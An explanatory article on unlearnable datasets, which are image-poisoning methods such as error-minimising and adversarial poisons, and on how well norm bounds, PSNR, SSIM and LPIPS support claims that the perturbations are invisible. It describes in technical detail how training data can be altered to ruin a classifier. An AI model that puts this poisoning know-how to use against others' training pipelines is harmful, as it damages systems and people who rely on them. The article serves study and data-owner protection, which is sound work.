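# Measuring imperceptibility and unlearnability in data poisoning attacks

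## What is an unlearnable dataset, and what two claims are made for it?

An unlearnable dataset is a set of training images altered slightly, with their labels unchanged, so that a model trained on them does poorly on unaltered images. The researchers who build these datasets are mostly concerned with photographs on the open web. Companies collect these photographs in bulk to train image-recognition systems, often without consent, and the owner of a public picture has little technical control over how they use it. An owner who alters pictures before publishing them could, in principle, make them useless for training without making them look any worse.

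CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection with 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) added a faint pattern of noise to every training photograph. It then trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, on the altered photographs, as a scraper might, and tested it on clean test photographs. The network classified 19.93% of them correctly, compared with 94.77% when it was trained on the originals and 10% for random guessing. The network may still reach high accuracy on the altered images, in which case the failure appears only when it is tested on clean ones (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*).

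Papers in this area usually test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, so readers can roughly compare their results. The method of Huang and colleagues scored 19.85% in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) and 24.82% in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), whose training recipe also gave a lower figure for clean data. Many papers also test on larger photographs, typically from a hundred ImageNet classes. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence from outside such benchmarks is still scarce for every kind of protective image perturbation.

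Data poisoning means altering training data to damage a model. An unlearnable dataset is a form of data poisoning that is meant to ruin the model's overall performance. Other forms have different aims. A backdoor attack produces a model that works normally until an image contains a hidden trigger (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*). Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify particular test images but leaves its general performance mostly intact.

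### The owner and the trainer

Papers differ on which side is the attacker. Fowl and colleagues call the person who alters the images the "poisoner" and the person who trains on them the "victim", while Liu and colleagues call the first a "defender" and the second an "attacker". "Data owner" and "trainer" are plainer terms.

Huang and colleagues assume that the owner has full access to the images that need protection but cannot influence the training. The owner also gets only one try, because they cannot recall images that others have already downloaded. Fowl and colleagues also assume that the owner does not know the trainer's network, its initial weights, or its training routine.

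In the setting Liu and colleagues describe, the trainer has the complete perturbed dataset but neither the clean originals nor the perturbations, which are the differences between the altered images and their originals. A trainer who had either could undo the protection by subtraction. Researchers who study these datasets usually have both, so they can run some analyses that a real trainer could not.

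The standard experiment also assumes that the owner perturbs every image in the training set, although Huang and colleagues describe an owner who controls only part of it. Fowl and colleagues defend the stronger assumption with the example of a social media company, which could process all its users' pictures before showing them to anyone.

### The two-level problem

Put formally, the owner faces an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem inside it:

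$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}}\big[\ell(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i) \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The second line describes what the trainer does. The $i$-th clean photograph is $x_i$, a list of pixel values (3,072 of them in CIFAR-10, for 32 × 32 positions and three colours), $y_i$ is its label, and $n$ is the number of photographs. The perturbation is $\delta_i$, so the trainer downloads $x_i+\delta_i$. The network is $f_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The trainer looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss on the perturbed images, and $\theta^*$ is the result.

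The first line is the owner's goal, which is to find perturbations that make the trainer's finished network do as badly as possible on clean images. The pair $(x,y)$ is a clean test image with its label, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}$ is the source of such pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over them. The final condition keeps each perturbation small by limiting its size, measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$, to the perturbation budget $\epsilon$.

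Nobody can solve this problem directly for a deep network. The parameters $\theta^*$ depend on every perturbation throughout training, so a single step towards better perturbations would require differentiating through the entire training run, as Fowl and colleagues note. For simpler models, such as support vector machines, the inner problem has an exact solution. For deep networks, the owner has to replace the problem with an easier one, usually solved using a surrogate, a model the owner trains as a stand-in for the trainer's. So no method guarantees that test loss will be high, and researchers have to check this by experiment.

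The owner must also decide how many different perturbations to make. Sample-wise perturbation gives every image its own $\delta_i$. Class-wise perturbation uses one pattern for all images with the same label, so CIFAR-10 needs ten patterns instead of 50,000. Huang and colleagues computed their class-wise noise from only a fifth of the training images, and it did slightly more damage than sample-wise noise, reducing ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 16.42%. They also warn that class-wise noise is easier to expose. In CIFAR-10, each pattern recurs in 5,000 images.

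### How nine methods make their perturbations

The CIFAR-10 case above uses error-minimising noise (EM). Huang and colleagues train a surrogate for a few steps on the perturbed images, then adjust each perturbation to reduce the surrogate's loss further. They alternate these two steps until the surrogate makes almost no errors. Networks learn by correcting errors, so the idea is that an image with almost no loss leaves nothing to correct. Both steps minimise training loss, and neither uses test loss.

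REM adapts EM to work against adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the training images to raise the network's loss and trains on the altered versions. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, found that these alterations raise the loss on EM images again, so they chose noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst alteration within a set radius.

Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP) takes the opposite approach. Fowl and colleagues train a network on clean images, freeze it, and alter each image until the frozen network misclassifies it. An altered image of a hen might be classified as an ostrich, but it keeps the label "hen". A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images scored 7.25% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues had earlier tried error-maximising noise on individual images and found it useless. Liu and colleagues attribute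 the difference to the number of optimisation steps, which was 20 in the earlier attempt and 250 in the later one.

*Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (NTGA; Yuan and Wu, 2021) comes closest to solving the two-level problem as written. It uses a formula that approximates what extremely wide neural networks will predict after a given amount of training. The formula is built on the neural tangent kernel, a similarity score between images. Because the formula replaces the inner problem, Yuan and Wu can adjust the perturbations to raise the loss on held-out images without training a network.

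PIL, from Liu and colleagues, needs only a simple linear classifier as its surrogate. It shapes each perturbation so that the classifier can predict the label from the perturbation alone and gains little from the rest of the image. Generating the perturbations for CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute of GPU time, compared with more than 15 hours for REM.

The other four methods do without a surrogate network:

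- LSP uses synthetic noise, made so that a linear classifier can tell the classes apart by the noise alone. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, report that it is about ten times faster than the methods before it.
- AR, or autoregressive noise, computes each value in the noise from its neighbours by a fixed rule. The rule differs from class to class, and random starting values give every image its own noise.
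- OPS changes one pixel per image, in the same place and to the same colour throughout a class. A search picks the place and colour for which the change is large and consistent across the class.
- CUDA passes every image of a class through the same small filter, which blurs it in a way particular to that class. The filter is class-wise, but the resulting perturbation depends on what is in the picture.

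### Shortcuts

These recipes look different, but the leading explanation for why they all work is that each adds a shortcut, an easily learned pattern that predicts the label in the training set but is absent from clean images. A network can use this pattern to bring its training loss close to zero without learning, for example, what a ship looks like. It has then learned little that helps it classify clean test images.

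Random noise perhaps illustrates this most clearly. When Fowl and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 image its own random noise, ResNet-18 still reached 90.52% accuracy. When Huang and colleagues gave all the images of a class the same random noise, the network stopped learning anything useful after about 15 passes through the data. Both experiments used random noise within the same budget, but the noise carried information about the label only in the second.

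Yu and colleagues showed that this explanation also applies to sample-wise methods, although Huang and colleagues had thought that their own sample-wise noise had no explicit link with the labels. Yu and colleagues examined the perturbations without the photographs and found that those of the leading methods were linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier could sort them by label almost perfectly. They then made LSP to show that separability is enough for an attack to succeed, even when the perturbations are too small to see.

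However, the perturbations don't have to be linearly separable. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with more methods. A linear classifier fitted the perturbations of EM, REM, TAP, NTGA and LSP with 100% accuracy. It reached only 39.58% on those of AR, less than the 53.88% it got on the clean photographs, yet AR still works. This counts against the idea that the shortcut must be linear more than it counts against shortcuts in general, because a convolutional network looks for local patterns and may easily pick up a texture that a linear classifier misses.

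TAP fits the account less well for another reason. Its perturbations are linearly separable, but Fowl and colleagues argue that they also contain real features of the wrong class. A network trained on ostrich features labeled "hen" will tend to classify clean ostriches as hens, which would explain accuracy below chance.

### The two claims

In their survey, Li and colleagues name two fundamental properties of unlearnable data. Imperceptibility means that people cannot tell the perturbed images from the originals, and unlearnability means that models cannot learn useful features from the perturbed images. Huang and colleagues aim for the strongest form of unlearnability, in which trained networks perform no better than random guessing.

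Either property is easy to achieve alone, since leaving a photograph untouched makes no visible change and replacing it with a plain grey square leaves nothing to learn from. Achieving both at once is harder, because a larger perturbation generally does more damage to the model but is also easier to see. A method therefore needs evidence for both claims about the same images.

Researchers usually support the claim of imperceptibility by citing the perturbation budget, most often a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value. They often add a similarity score such as SSIM, which uses a formula to compare the perturbed image with the original. The standard protocol, as Li and colleagues describe it, does not include having people look at the images.

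The evidence for unlearnability is a drop in clean test accuracy. The experimenter trains one network on the clean dataset and another with the same architecture on the perturbed dataset, then compares the two on clean test images. Li and colleagues treat resistance to other training procedures and transfer to other networks as separate qualities, each with its own tests, so a dataset can count as unlearnable based on one network and one training procedure.

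## What does a norm bound say about a poisoned image?

A norm sums up the size of a whole perturbation, all 3,072 changes in the case of a CIFAR-10 photograph, in one number. Three norms are common in this area:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{j : \delta_j \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \delta_j^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the change to the $j$-th value and $d$ is the number of values. Each value runs from 0 (no light) to 1 (full intensity) in 255 steps, so 8/255 means eight steps, or about 3% of the range. Some papers write the same limit as 8 or round it to 0.03.

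The L0 norm counts the values that change. A limit on it leaves most of the image untouched but lets the rest change by any amount. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, with each treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A limit on it caps the overall size of the change, which the data owner can spread over the whole image or concentrate in a few values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit on it keeps every value near the original but lets all of them change. The usual limit of 8/255 is on the L-infinity norm.

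### Two perturbations of the same size

Suppose an owner moves every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph up or down by exactly 8/255. The L2 norm of this perturbation is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. If the owner instead changes only one pixel, from black to white, three values change by 1 and the L2 norm is √3, or about 1.73.

The first altered photograph has a faint grain all over, or is slightly brighter if every change is an increase, while the second has a white dot. PSNR, which restates the mean squared change in decibels, is about 30.1 dB for both, so it doesn't distinguish them either. The other two norms do, since the L0 norm is 3,072 for the first and 3 for the second, and the L-infinity norm is 0.03 for the first and 1 for the second.

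Even all three norms together do not determine what a perturbation looks like, because none of them depends on where the changes are or whether they are positive or negative. Shuffling the 3,072 changes leaves every norm the same. Two of the simple class-wise perturbations that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested have essentially equal norms but look different. One is random noise, which goes up or down by 8/255 independently across the image and looks like fine grain. The other, Regions-4, divides the image into four squares and shifts the colour of each square evenly by 8/255, so it looks like four tinted tiles.

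### How 8/255 became the default

The budget comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered so that an already trained network misclassifies them. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) was an early paper to use budgets on the 0–255 scale. They altered 50,000 ImageNet photographs with limits from 2 to 128. At 128, their simplest method made the pictures unrecognisable even to people. They kept their later experiments to 16 or less, partly because such changes are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)". They did not test this judgement on viewers.

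In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and gave no visual argument for the number. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 0.3, or about 76/255, which is nearly ten times as large. They said the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, but left fuller notions of it to future research.

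A norm bound was probably good enough for research on adversarial training, which aimed to train networks that resist every perturbation in a stated set. Such a result is meaningful whether or not people can see the perturbations. The owner of an unlearnable dataset, however, wants to publish the images and needs them to look normal.

Huang and colleagues adopted the 8/255 bound for unlearnable datasets. They wrote that noise within this bound is imperceptible to human observers "according to previous studies in adversarial research", but did not name a study. Five years later, Liu and colleagues called 8/255 "commonly considered imperceptible" and cited Huang and colleagues. Adversarial research also still relies on precedent for the number. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, adopts 8/255 for most of its datasets as "similar to all previous works".

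These papers cite a long line of earlier work for the default but do not measure visibility. Researchers who judged visibility by eye have also set quite different limits. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a perturbation of 16/255 on CIFAR-10 as "barely detectable" and treats anything larger as visible. *SORA* lowers the limit to 3/255 for greyscale medical images to keep the changes imperceptible and the labels correct. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), viewers spotted adversarial perturbations of 8/255 more than 80% of the time.

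It's also unclear whether poisoning needs a budget this large. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tested its own method at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the method reduced clean test accuracy to 11.3% at 2/255, nearly as low as the 8.1% at the default 8/255.

### Published budgets on one scale

Poisoning methods don't all use the same norm, so comparing their budgets takes some conversion. For any perturbation,

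$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty ,$$

and √d is about 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image. The left side becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right side when all values change by the same amount. The gap between these two cases is wide, so a limit on one norm says fairly little about the other.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues list the published norm limits for most of the methods. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (Kim and Sandoval-Segura, 2024) reports the measured perturbation norms for several of them, averaged over all the CIFAR-10 training images.

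| Method | Published limit | Largest possible L2 norm | Average L2 norm | Average L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | L-infinity ≤ 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| TAP | L-infinity ≤ 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.45 | 0.03 |
| REM | L-infinity ≤ 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| NTGA, PIL | L-infinity ≤ 8/255 | 1.74 | not measured | not measured |
| LSP | L2 ≤ (6/255)√d | 1.30 | not measured | not measured |
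| AR | L2 ≤ 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| OPS | none | 1.73 (one pixel) | 1.07 | 0.68 |
| CUDA | none | no useful limit | 6.63 | 0.54 |

AR has the smallest budget by L2 norm. Spread evenly over the image, it comes to about 4.6/255 per value, compared with 6/255 for LSP and 8/255 for EM. But an L2 bound allows uneven changes, and AR's largest change to a single value averages 0.09, or about 23/255, nearly three times EM's limit for any value. AR's budget is therefore not simply stricter than EM's, since each allows some perturbations that the other forbids.

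LSP's reported budget differs between papers. Liu and colleagues give it as an L2 norm of at most 1, the same as AR's, while the figure from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues works out to 1.30.

Papers call OPS unbounded because no limit applies to the colour of the one pixel it alters. But changing one pixel gives an L2 norm of at most √3, slightly less than EM's limit allows, and in practice OPS has a smaller L2 norm than EM, TAP or REM. Its perturbation is still noticeable, as Kim and Sandoval-Segura point out. An L2 limit of 1.74 would admit every OPS image, whereas the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 would exclude nearly all of them.

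CUDA's average L2 norm is more than four times EM's, and its blur is visible. According to Kim and Sandoval-Segura, the developers of OPS and CUDA defend unbounded perturbations on the grounds that the picture's content survives and that larger changes hold up better against adversarial training. This is reasonable for an owner who only needs viewers to recognise the picture, but dropping the claim that viewers will notice nothing makes the problem easier.

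### What happens to CUDA on an equal budget

Liu and colleagues measured how much CUDA's effectiveness depends on changes larger than 8/255. They made a second version of CUDA with every change clipped to that limit, and trained ResNet-18 on both versions under the same conditions.

| Training data (CIFAR-10) | Clean test accuracy, no augmentation | Clean test accuracy, basic augmentation |
|---|---|---|
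| Clean | 83.93% | 91.45% |
| CUDA, original | 10.35% | 24.74% |
| CUDA, clipped to 8/255 | 65.47% | 87.45% |
| EM | 21.43% | 24.82% |

Basic augmentation is the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping the training images. With this augmentation, the original CUDA lowers accuracy by about 67 percentage points and the clipped version lowers it by 4.

The comparison with EM shows how unequal budgets can mislead. With basic augmentation, the original CUDA and EM leave almost the same accuracy, but CUDA needs a much larger perturbation to do so and loses nearly all its effect at the size EM uses. A table of accuracies alone would hide this difference. Readers could also underrate CUDA, because Liu and colleagues include only the clipped version in their main tables and put the original in an appendix. Someone who read only the main tables could conclude that CUDA barely works, even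 though the original works about as well as EM.

The clipped result may also be a little unfair to CUDA. Clipping cuts off the blur where it is strongest, such as at sharp edges, which distorts the regular pattern the network is supposed to learn. A weaker blur designed within the 8/255 budget from the start might do better. The experiment shows that this blur fails when clipped to the budget, but not how well the best blur within the budget would do.

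Giving two attacks the same bound in one norm does not make their bounds equal in other norms. If each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, AR would have to give up its largest changes but could make more small ones. A fair comparison therefore has to specify the norm as well as the size of the bound, and a different norm could change the ranking.

### The same budget on a larger picture

An ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the same perturbation budget means something different for the two datasets.

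The change is greatest for L2 limits. An L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over the larger picture, allows about 0.66/255 per value, which is less than one step of an ordinary image file. LSP's limit avoids this because it grows with √d, which keeps it at an average of 6/255 per value. Turning one black pixel white still gives an L2 norm of 1.73, but that pixel is now one of 50,176 instead of one of 1,024. If both pictures are 10 cm wide on a screen, the pixel is about 3 mm across in the small one and less than half a millimetre in the large one.

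Attacks limited by the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, tend to alter a few scattered pixels strongly. In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) found that these changes were obvious in CIFAR images and much less visible in ImageNet images.

An L-infinity limit allows the same change to each value at any resolution, but the visibility of that change can still differ between resolutions, depending on its pattern. At a given display size, noise that varies from pixel to pixel becomes finer and harder to see as the pixels shrink. An even tint over a quarter of the picture covers the same area at any resolution, so the extra pixels don't make it harder to see.

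Researchers have adjusted the limit in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues doubled theirs to 16/255 for ImageNet. Tran and colleagues halved theirs, from 0.03 on CIFAR to 0.015, following the settings of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences against adversarial examples. Two attacks described as "within the standard budget" can therefore have limits that differ fourfold on the same kind of photograph.

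### What the bound can and cannot establish

Norm bounds have strong practical advantages. Checking a bound takes one subtraction per value and gives an exact answer. The answer does not depend on a screen, a viewer or a trained network, so two laboratories with the same images will get the same result. The bound also holds for every image in the dataset, while a good average score can hide a few badly damaged images. The owner can easily enforce the bound while making the perturbations by moving any value that has passed the limit back to it after each step, as Kurakin and colleagues did.

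*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) accepts that two images look alike once they are close enough in some norm. Few people would dispute this for a change of 1/255, the smallest that an ordinary image file can record. But a norm cannot determine how close is close enough, because it depends only on pixel values and not on human sight.

The same norm bound probably also allows more noticeable changes in some images than in others. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects that norms treat all pixels the same, although edges matter more to viewers. He adds that a small perturbation is easier to notice on a sketch, which has no background texture to hide it. It should likewise be easier to notice on clear sky than on grass. Borji also warns that removing important edges can change what people see while adding little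 to the norm. At 8/255, the owner can erase only faint edges, where neighbouring areas differ by 16 steps or fewer, by moving each area up to eight steps towards the other.

Two images can also look the same and still be far apart in norm. Suppose a 32 × 32 image is black on the left half and white on the right, and the boundary moves by one pixel. Most people would not notice without a side-by-side comparison. But 32 pixels have switched between black and white in all three color channels, so the L-infinity norm of the change is 1 and the L2 norm is √96, or about 9.8. This is more than five times the largest L2 norm possible under an L-infinity bound of 8/255, and larger than the average for CUDA's visible blur.

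The same is true of real photographs. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) slightly rotated, scaled and shifted every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set, then measured how far each altered picture was from its original in three norms. None of the altered pictures fell within the usual budgets, though people would find them very similar to the originals.

A larger budget would not solve this. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that any limit loose enough to admit a one-pixel shift also admits images that look plainly different from the original. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) suggests combining several kinds of small change, each with its own limit, such as a slight rotation, a short shift and a small change in pixel values. This would cover more of the images that look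 unchanged, but someone would still have to decide how much rotation a viewer will overlook.

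## What do SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS add?

Because norms ignore both the picture and the arrangement of the changes, many papers add a similarity score, usually PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

### PSNR

PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared changes:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\delta_j^2$$

Each change $\delta_j$ is in steps on the 0–255 scale, and $d$ is the number of values in the image. The sum is the square of the L2 norm. For images of one size, PSNR is therefore just the L2 norm on a decibel scale, reversed so that a higher value means the two images are closer. Doubling every change lowers PSNR by about 6 dB in any image. Published figures fit this. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured an average L2 norm of 6.63 for CUDA, which converts to 18.4 dB, and Liu and colleagues report a PSNR of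 18.8 dB for the same method.

PSNR is easier to compare across image sizes than the L2 norm because it uses an average over all values, but it adds nothing else. Liu and colleagues write that a PSNR above 30 dB and an SSIM above 0.95 are widely regarded as signs of a high-quality image. Every perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 meets this PSNR threshold, including Regions-4 with its four tinted tiles. A PSNR of 30 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change (the square root of the MSE) of 8.06 steps. If no value changes by more than 8 steps, the root-mean-square change cannot exceed 8, so PSNR cannot fall below 30.07 dB.

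### SSIM

SSIM compares the two images one small window at a time. If $x$ is a window of the original and $y$ is the same window of the altered image, then

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}.$$

The averages of the two windows are $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, and their variances are $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ is large when the light and dark parts of the two windows coincide. On the 0–255 scale, the standard constants are $c_1 = (0.01 \times 255)^2 \approx 6.5$ and $c_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$. They prevent division by zero in black or featureless windows and determine how much a small change there affects SSIM.

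The second fraction splits in two, with $c_3 = c_2/2$, which gives a product of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}}_{\text{brightness}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}}_{\text{contrast}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_{xy} + c_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+c_3}}_{\text{structure}}$$

The brightness term falls below 1 when the two windows' averages differ, and the contrast term falls below 1 when one window varies more than the other. The structure term is close to the correlation between the windows, so it falls when the pattern inside them changes.

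To get the SSIM of a whole image, a program moves the window across it one pixel at a time, computes this value at every position, and averages the results. The original 2004 version uses windows of 11 × 11 pixels and gives more weight to pixels near the centre of each window.

### Three changes of eight steps

If a data owner raises or lowers every pixel value in an image patch by exactly 8 on the 0–255 scale, the L-infinity norm is always 8/255 and PSNR is always 30.1 dB, but SSIM depends on the patch and on which values go up or down.

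| Original patch | Change | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no detail | Random, up or down by 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 |
| Textured, standard deviation 40 | Random, up or down by 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.98 |
| Mid-grey (128) | Up by 8 everywhere | 30.1 dB | 0.998 |

In the flat patch, the original has no variance and the altered version has a variance of 8² = 64. The average stays the same, so the score is $c_2/(64+c_2)$, or 58.5/122.5. In the textured patch, the noise raises the variance from 1,600 to 1,664, a small proportional increase, and the score is (3,200 + 58.5)/(3,264 + 58.5). The uniform shift doesn't change the variance or pattern, so only the brightness term changes, and it changes little because 128 and 136 are proportionally close.

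For random noise with a standard deviation of $\nu$ in a patch with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the calculation reduces to

$$\text{SSIM} \approx 1 - \frac{\nu^2}{2\sigma^2+\nu^2+c_2}.$$

Noise of 8 steps gives an SSIM of 0.80 when $\sigma$ is 10 and 0.93 when $\sigma$ is 20. SSIM reaches 0.95 only when $\sigma$ is about 24.

This resembles contrast masking, in which busy detail hides small changes that people would notice on a plain surface. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, measure the same effect more directly. Their perturbation sensitivity distance divides the change at each pixel by the standard deviation of the surrounding square of pixels, then adds up the results. A change of 8 steps counts as 0.2 where the standard deviation is 40 and as 2 where it is 4. This distinction, which no norm makes, is the main thing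 SSIM adds.

SSIM is only a rough model of masking, though. A window with one sharp edge between two smooth areas, with values of 88 and 168, also has a standard deviation of 40. Noise in this window scores 0.98, the same as in texture, even though the smooth areas do little to hide it.

The brightness term also penalises uniform tints very little, except in dark areas. Shifting a mid-grey patch by 25 steps still scores 0.98, but raising a patch from 10 to 18 scores 0.85, and raising pure black to 8 scores 0.09.

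### LPIPS

LPIPS compares the responses of a neural network to the two images. The network is an ordinary classifier, often AlexNet, that has already learned to recognise ImageNet photographs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Feed both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers. At each position in the picture, a layer gives a list of numbers, one for each feature it detects.
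2. Scale each list to length 1, so that only the balance between features matters.
3. Subtract the two lists at each position, multiply each difference by a weight for that feature, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over positions within each layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols,

$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p=1}^{N_l} \big\| w_l \odot \big(\hat f_{l,p}(x) - \hat f_{l,p}(y)\big)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

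where $\hat f_{l,p}(x)$ is the scaled list from layer $l$ at position $p$, $N_l$ is the number of positions, $w_l$ holds the weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Identical images score 0.

The weights in LPIPS come from human judgements. People saw a patch of 64 × 64 pixels with two distorted versions of it, and chose the version they thought was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, compression and the artefacts of image-processing networks. The weights were then fitted so that the chosen version would tend to have the smaller distance.

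LPIPS was fitted to people's choices between two distorted patches. The participants did not say whether they could see a distortion, so the scores rank distortions but give no threshold at which a change becomes visible. Many poisoning methods optimise perturbations to change the features of a surrogate network. LPIPS measures changes in the features of a similar network, so it could rate these perturbations as larger than they look. An owner could also optimise a perturbation to keep LPIPS low, so that the metric understates how visible the perturbation is.

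### Scores measured at 8/255

The most careful measurements at the usual budget are of adversarial examples, which test-time attacks produce. These measurements are only a rough guide to poisons, because SSIM can vary a lot within one budget, as the worked example shows.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for testing detectors of AI-generated images. It perturbs 24,000 real and generated images, each 256 pixels square, with three attacks at three budgets. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) perturbs photographs from three question-answering datasets at 8/255. For comparison, it also scores two harmless operations, resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG and cropping it by two pixels before resizing it.

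| Source | Change to the image | Mean SSIM | Mean LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack, 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack, 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack, 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Attack, 8/255 | 0.892 | 0.067 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | JPEG at quality 95 | 0.967 | 0.006 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.696 | 0.074 |

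The harmless operations make the scores easier to interpret. The attack changes a picture about as much as the small crop does when measured by LPIPS, but far less when measured by SSIM. Its LPIPS change is also eleven times that of the JPEG. SSIM, like a norm, compares values at the same positions, so its score drops when the contents of a picture move slightly. Someone could use SSIM and the crop to show that the perturbation is gentler than an everyday edit, but could not show this with the JPEG.

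Neither group claims that its images look unchanged. Eddoubi and colleagues write that a better score supports a claim of lower measured distortion, not human imperceptibility, and they decline to call their perturbations imperceptible at any budget. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe their perturbations as "small, but not strictly imperceptible", and add that they are visible on close inspection in a minority of images.

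Some pictures degrade much more than the average. The lowest SSIM among Khanmohammadi and colleagues' images is 0.666, and the highest LPIPS is 0.385. The worst picture at 8/255, as measured by LPIPS, has changed almost as much as the average RAID picture at four times that budget. Eddoubi and colleagues report an LPIPS standard deviation of 0.07 at 8/255, nearly as large as the mean of 0.09.

SSIM also averages over windows within each picture. If a tenth of a photograph is flat sky and the rest is texture with a standard deviation of 40, random noise of 8 steps scores about 0.93 overall, although the sky alone scores 0.48. Viewers can notice the perturbation from the grain in the sky alone, so the lowest scores in a dataset, and the lowest-scoring windows in a picture, are more informative than the mean for a claim that people will see nothing wrong.

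### Scores reported for poisoned images

Papers on unlearnable datasets often give less than this. *When Priors Backfire* (2026), which proposes a method called BAIT, supports its claim of imperceptibility in an appendix with sample images from three collections, and concludes from them that human observers will not perceive the changes. Sample images let readers judge for themselves, but only on a handful of images, usually printed small.

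Liu and colleagues give PSNR and SSIM for their poisons. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) introduces a method that hides the shapes of a second picture inside each photograph, and reports PSNR for five methods on part of ImageNet. The root-mean-square changes below follow from PSNR.

| Method | Photographs | PSNR | Root-mean-square change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
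| NTGA | CIFAR-10 | 30.2 dB | 7.9 steps | 0.98 |
| PIL | CIFAR-10 | 30.2 dB | 7.9 steps | 0.95 |
| CUDA | CIFAR-10 | 18.8 dB | 29.3 steps | 0.80 |
| Deep hiding | ImageNet subset | 36.25 dB | 3.9 steps | not given |
| TAP | ImageNet subset | 35.86 dB | 4.1 steps | not given |
| EM | ImageNet subset | 34.17 dB | 5.0 steps | not given |
| REM | ImageNet subset | 33.96 dB | 5.1 steps | not given |
| LSP | ImageNet subset | 23.59 dB | 16.9 steps | not given |

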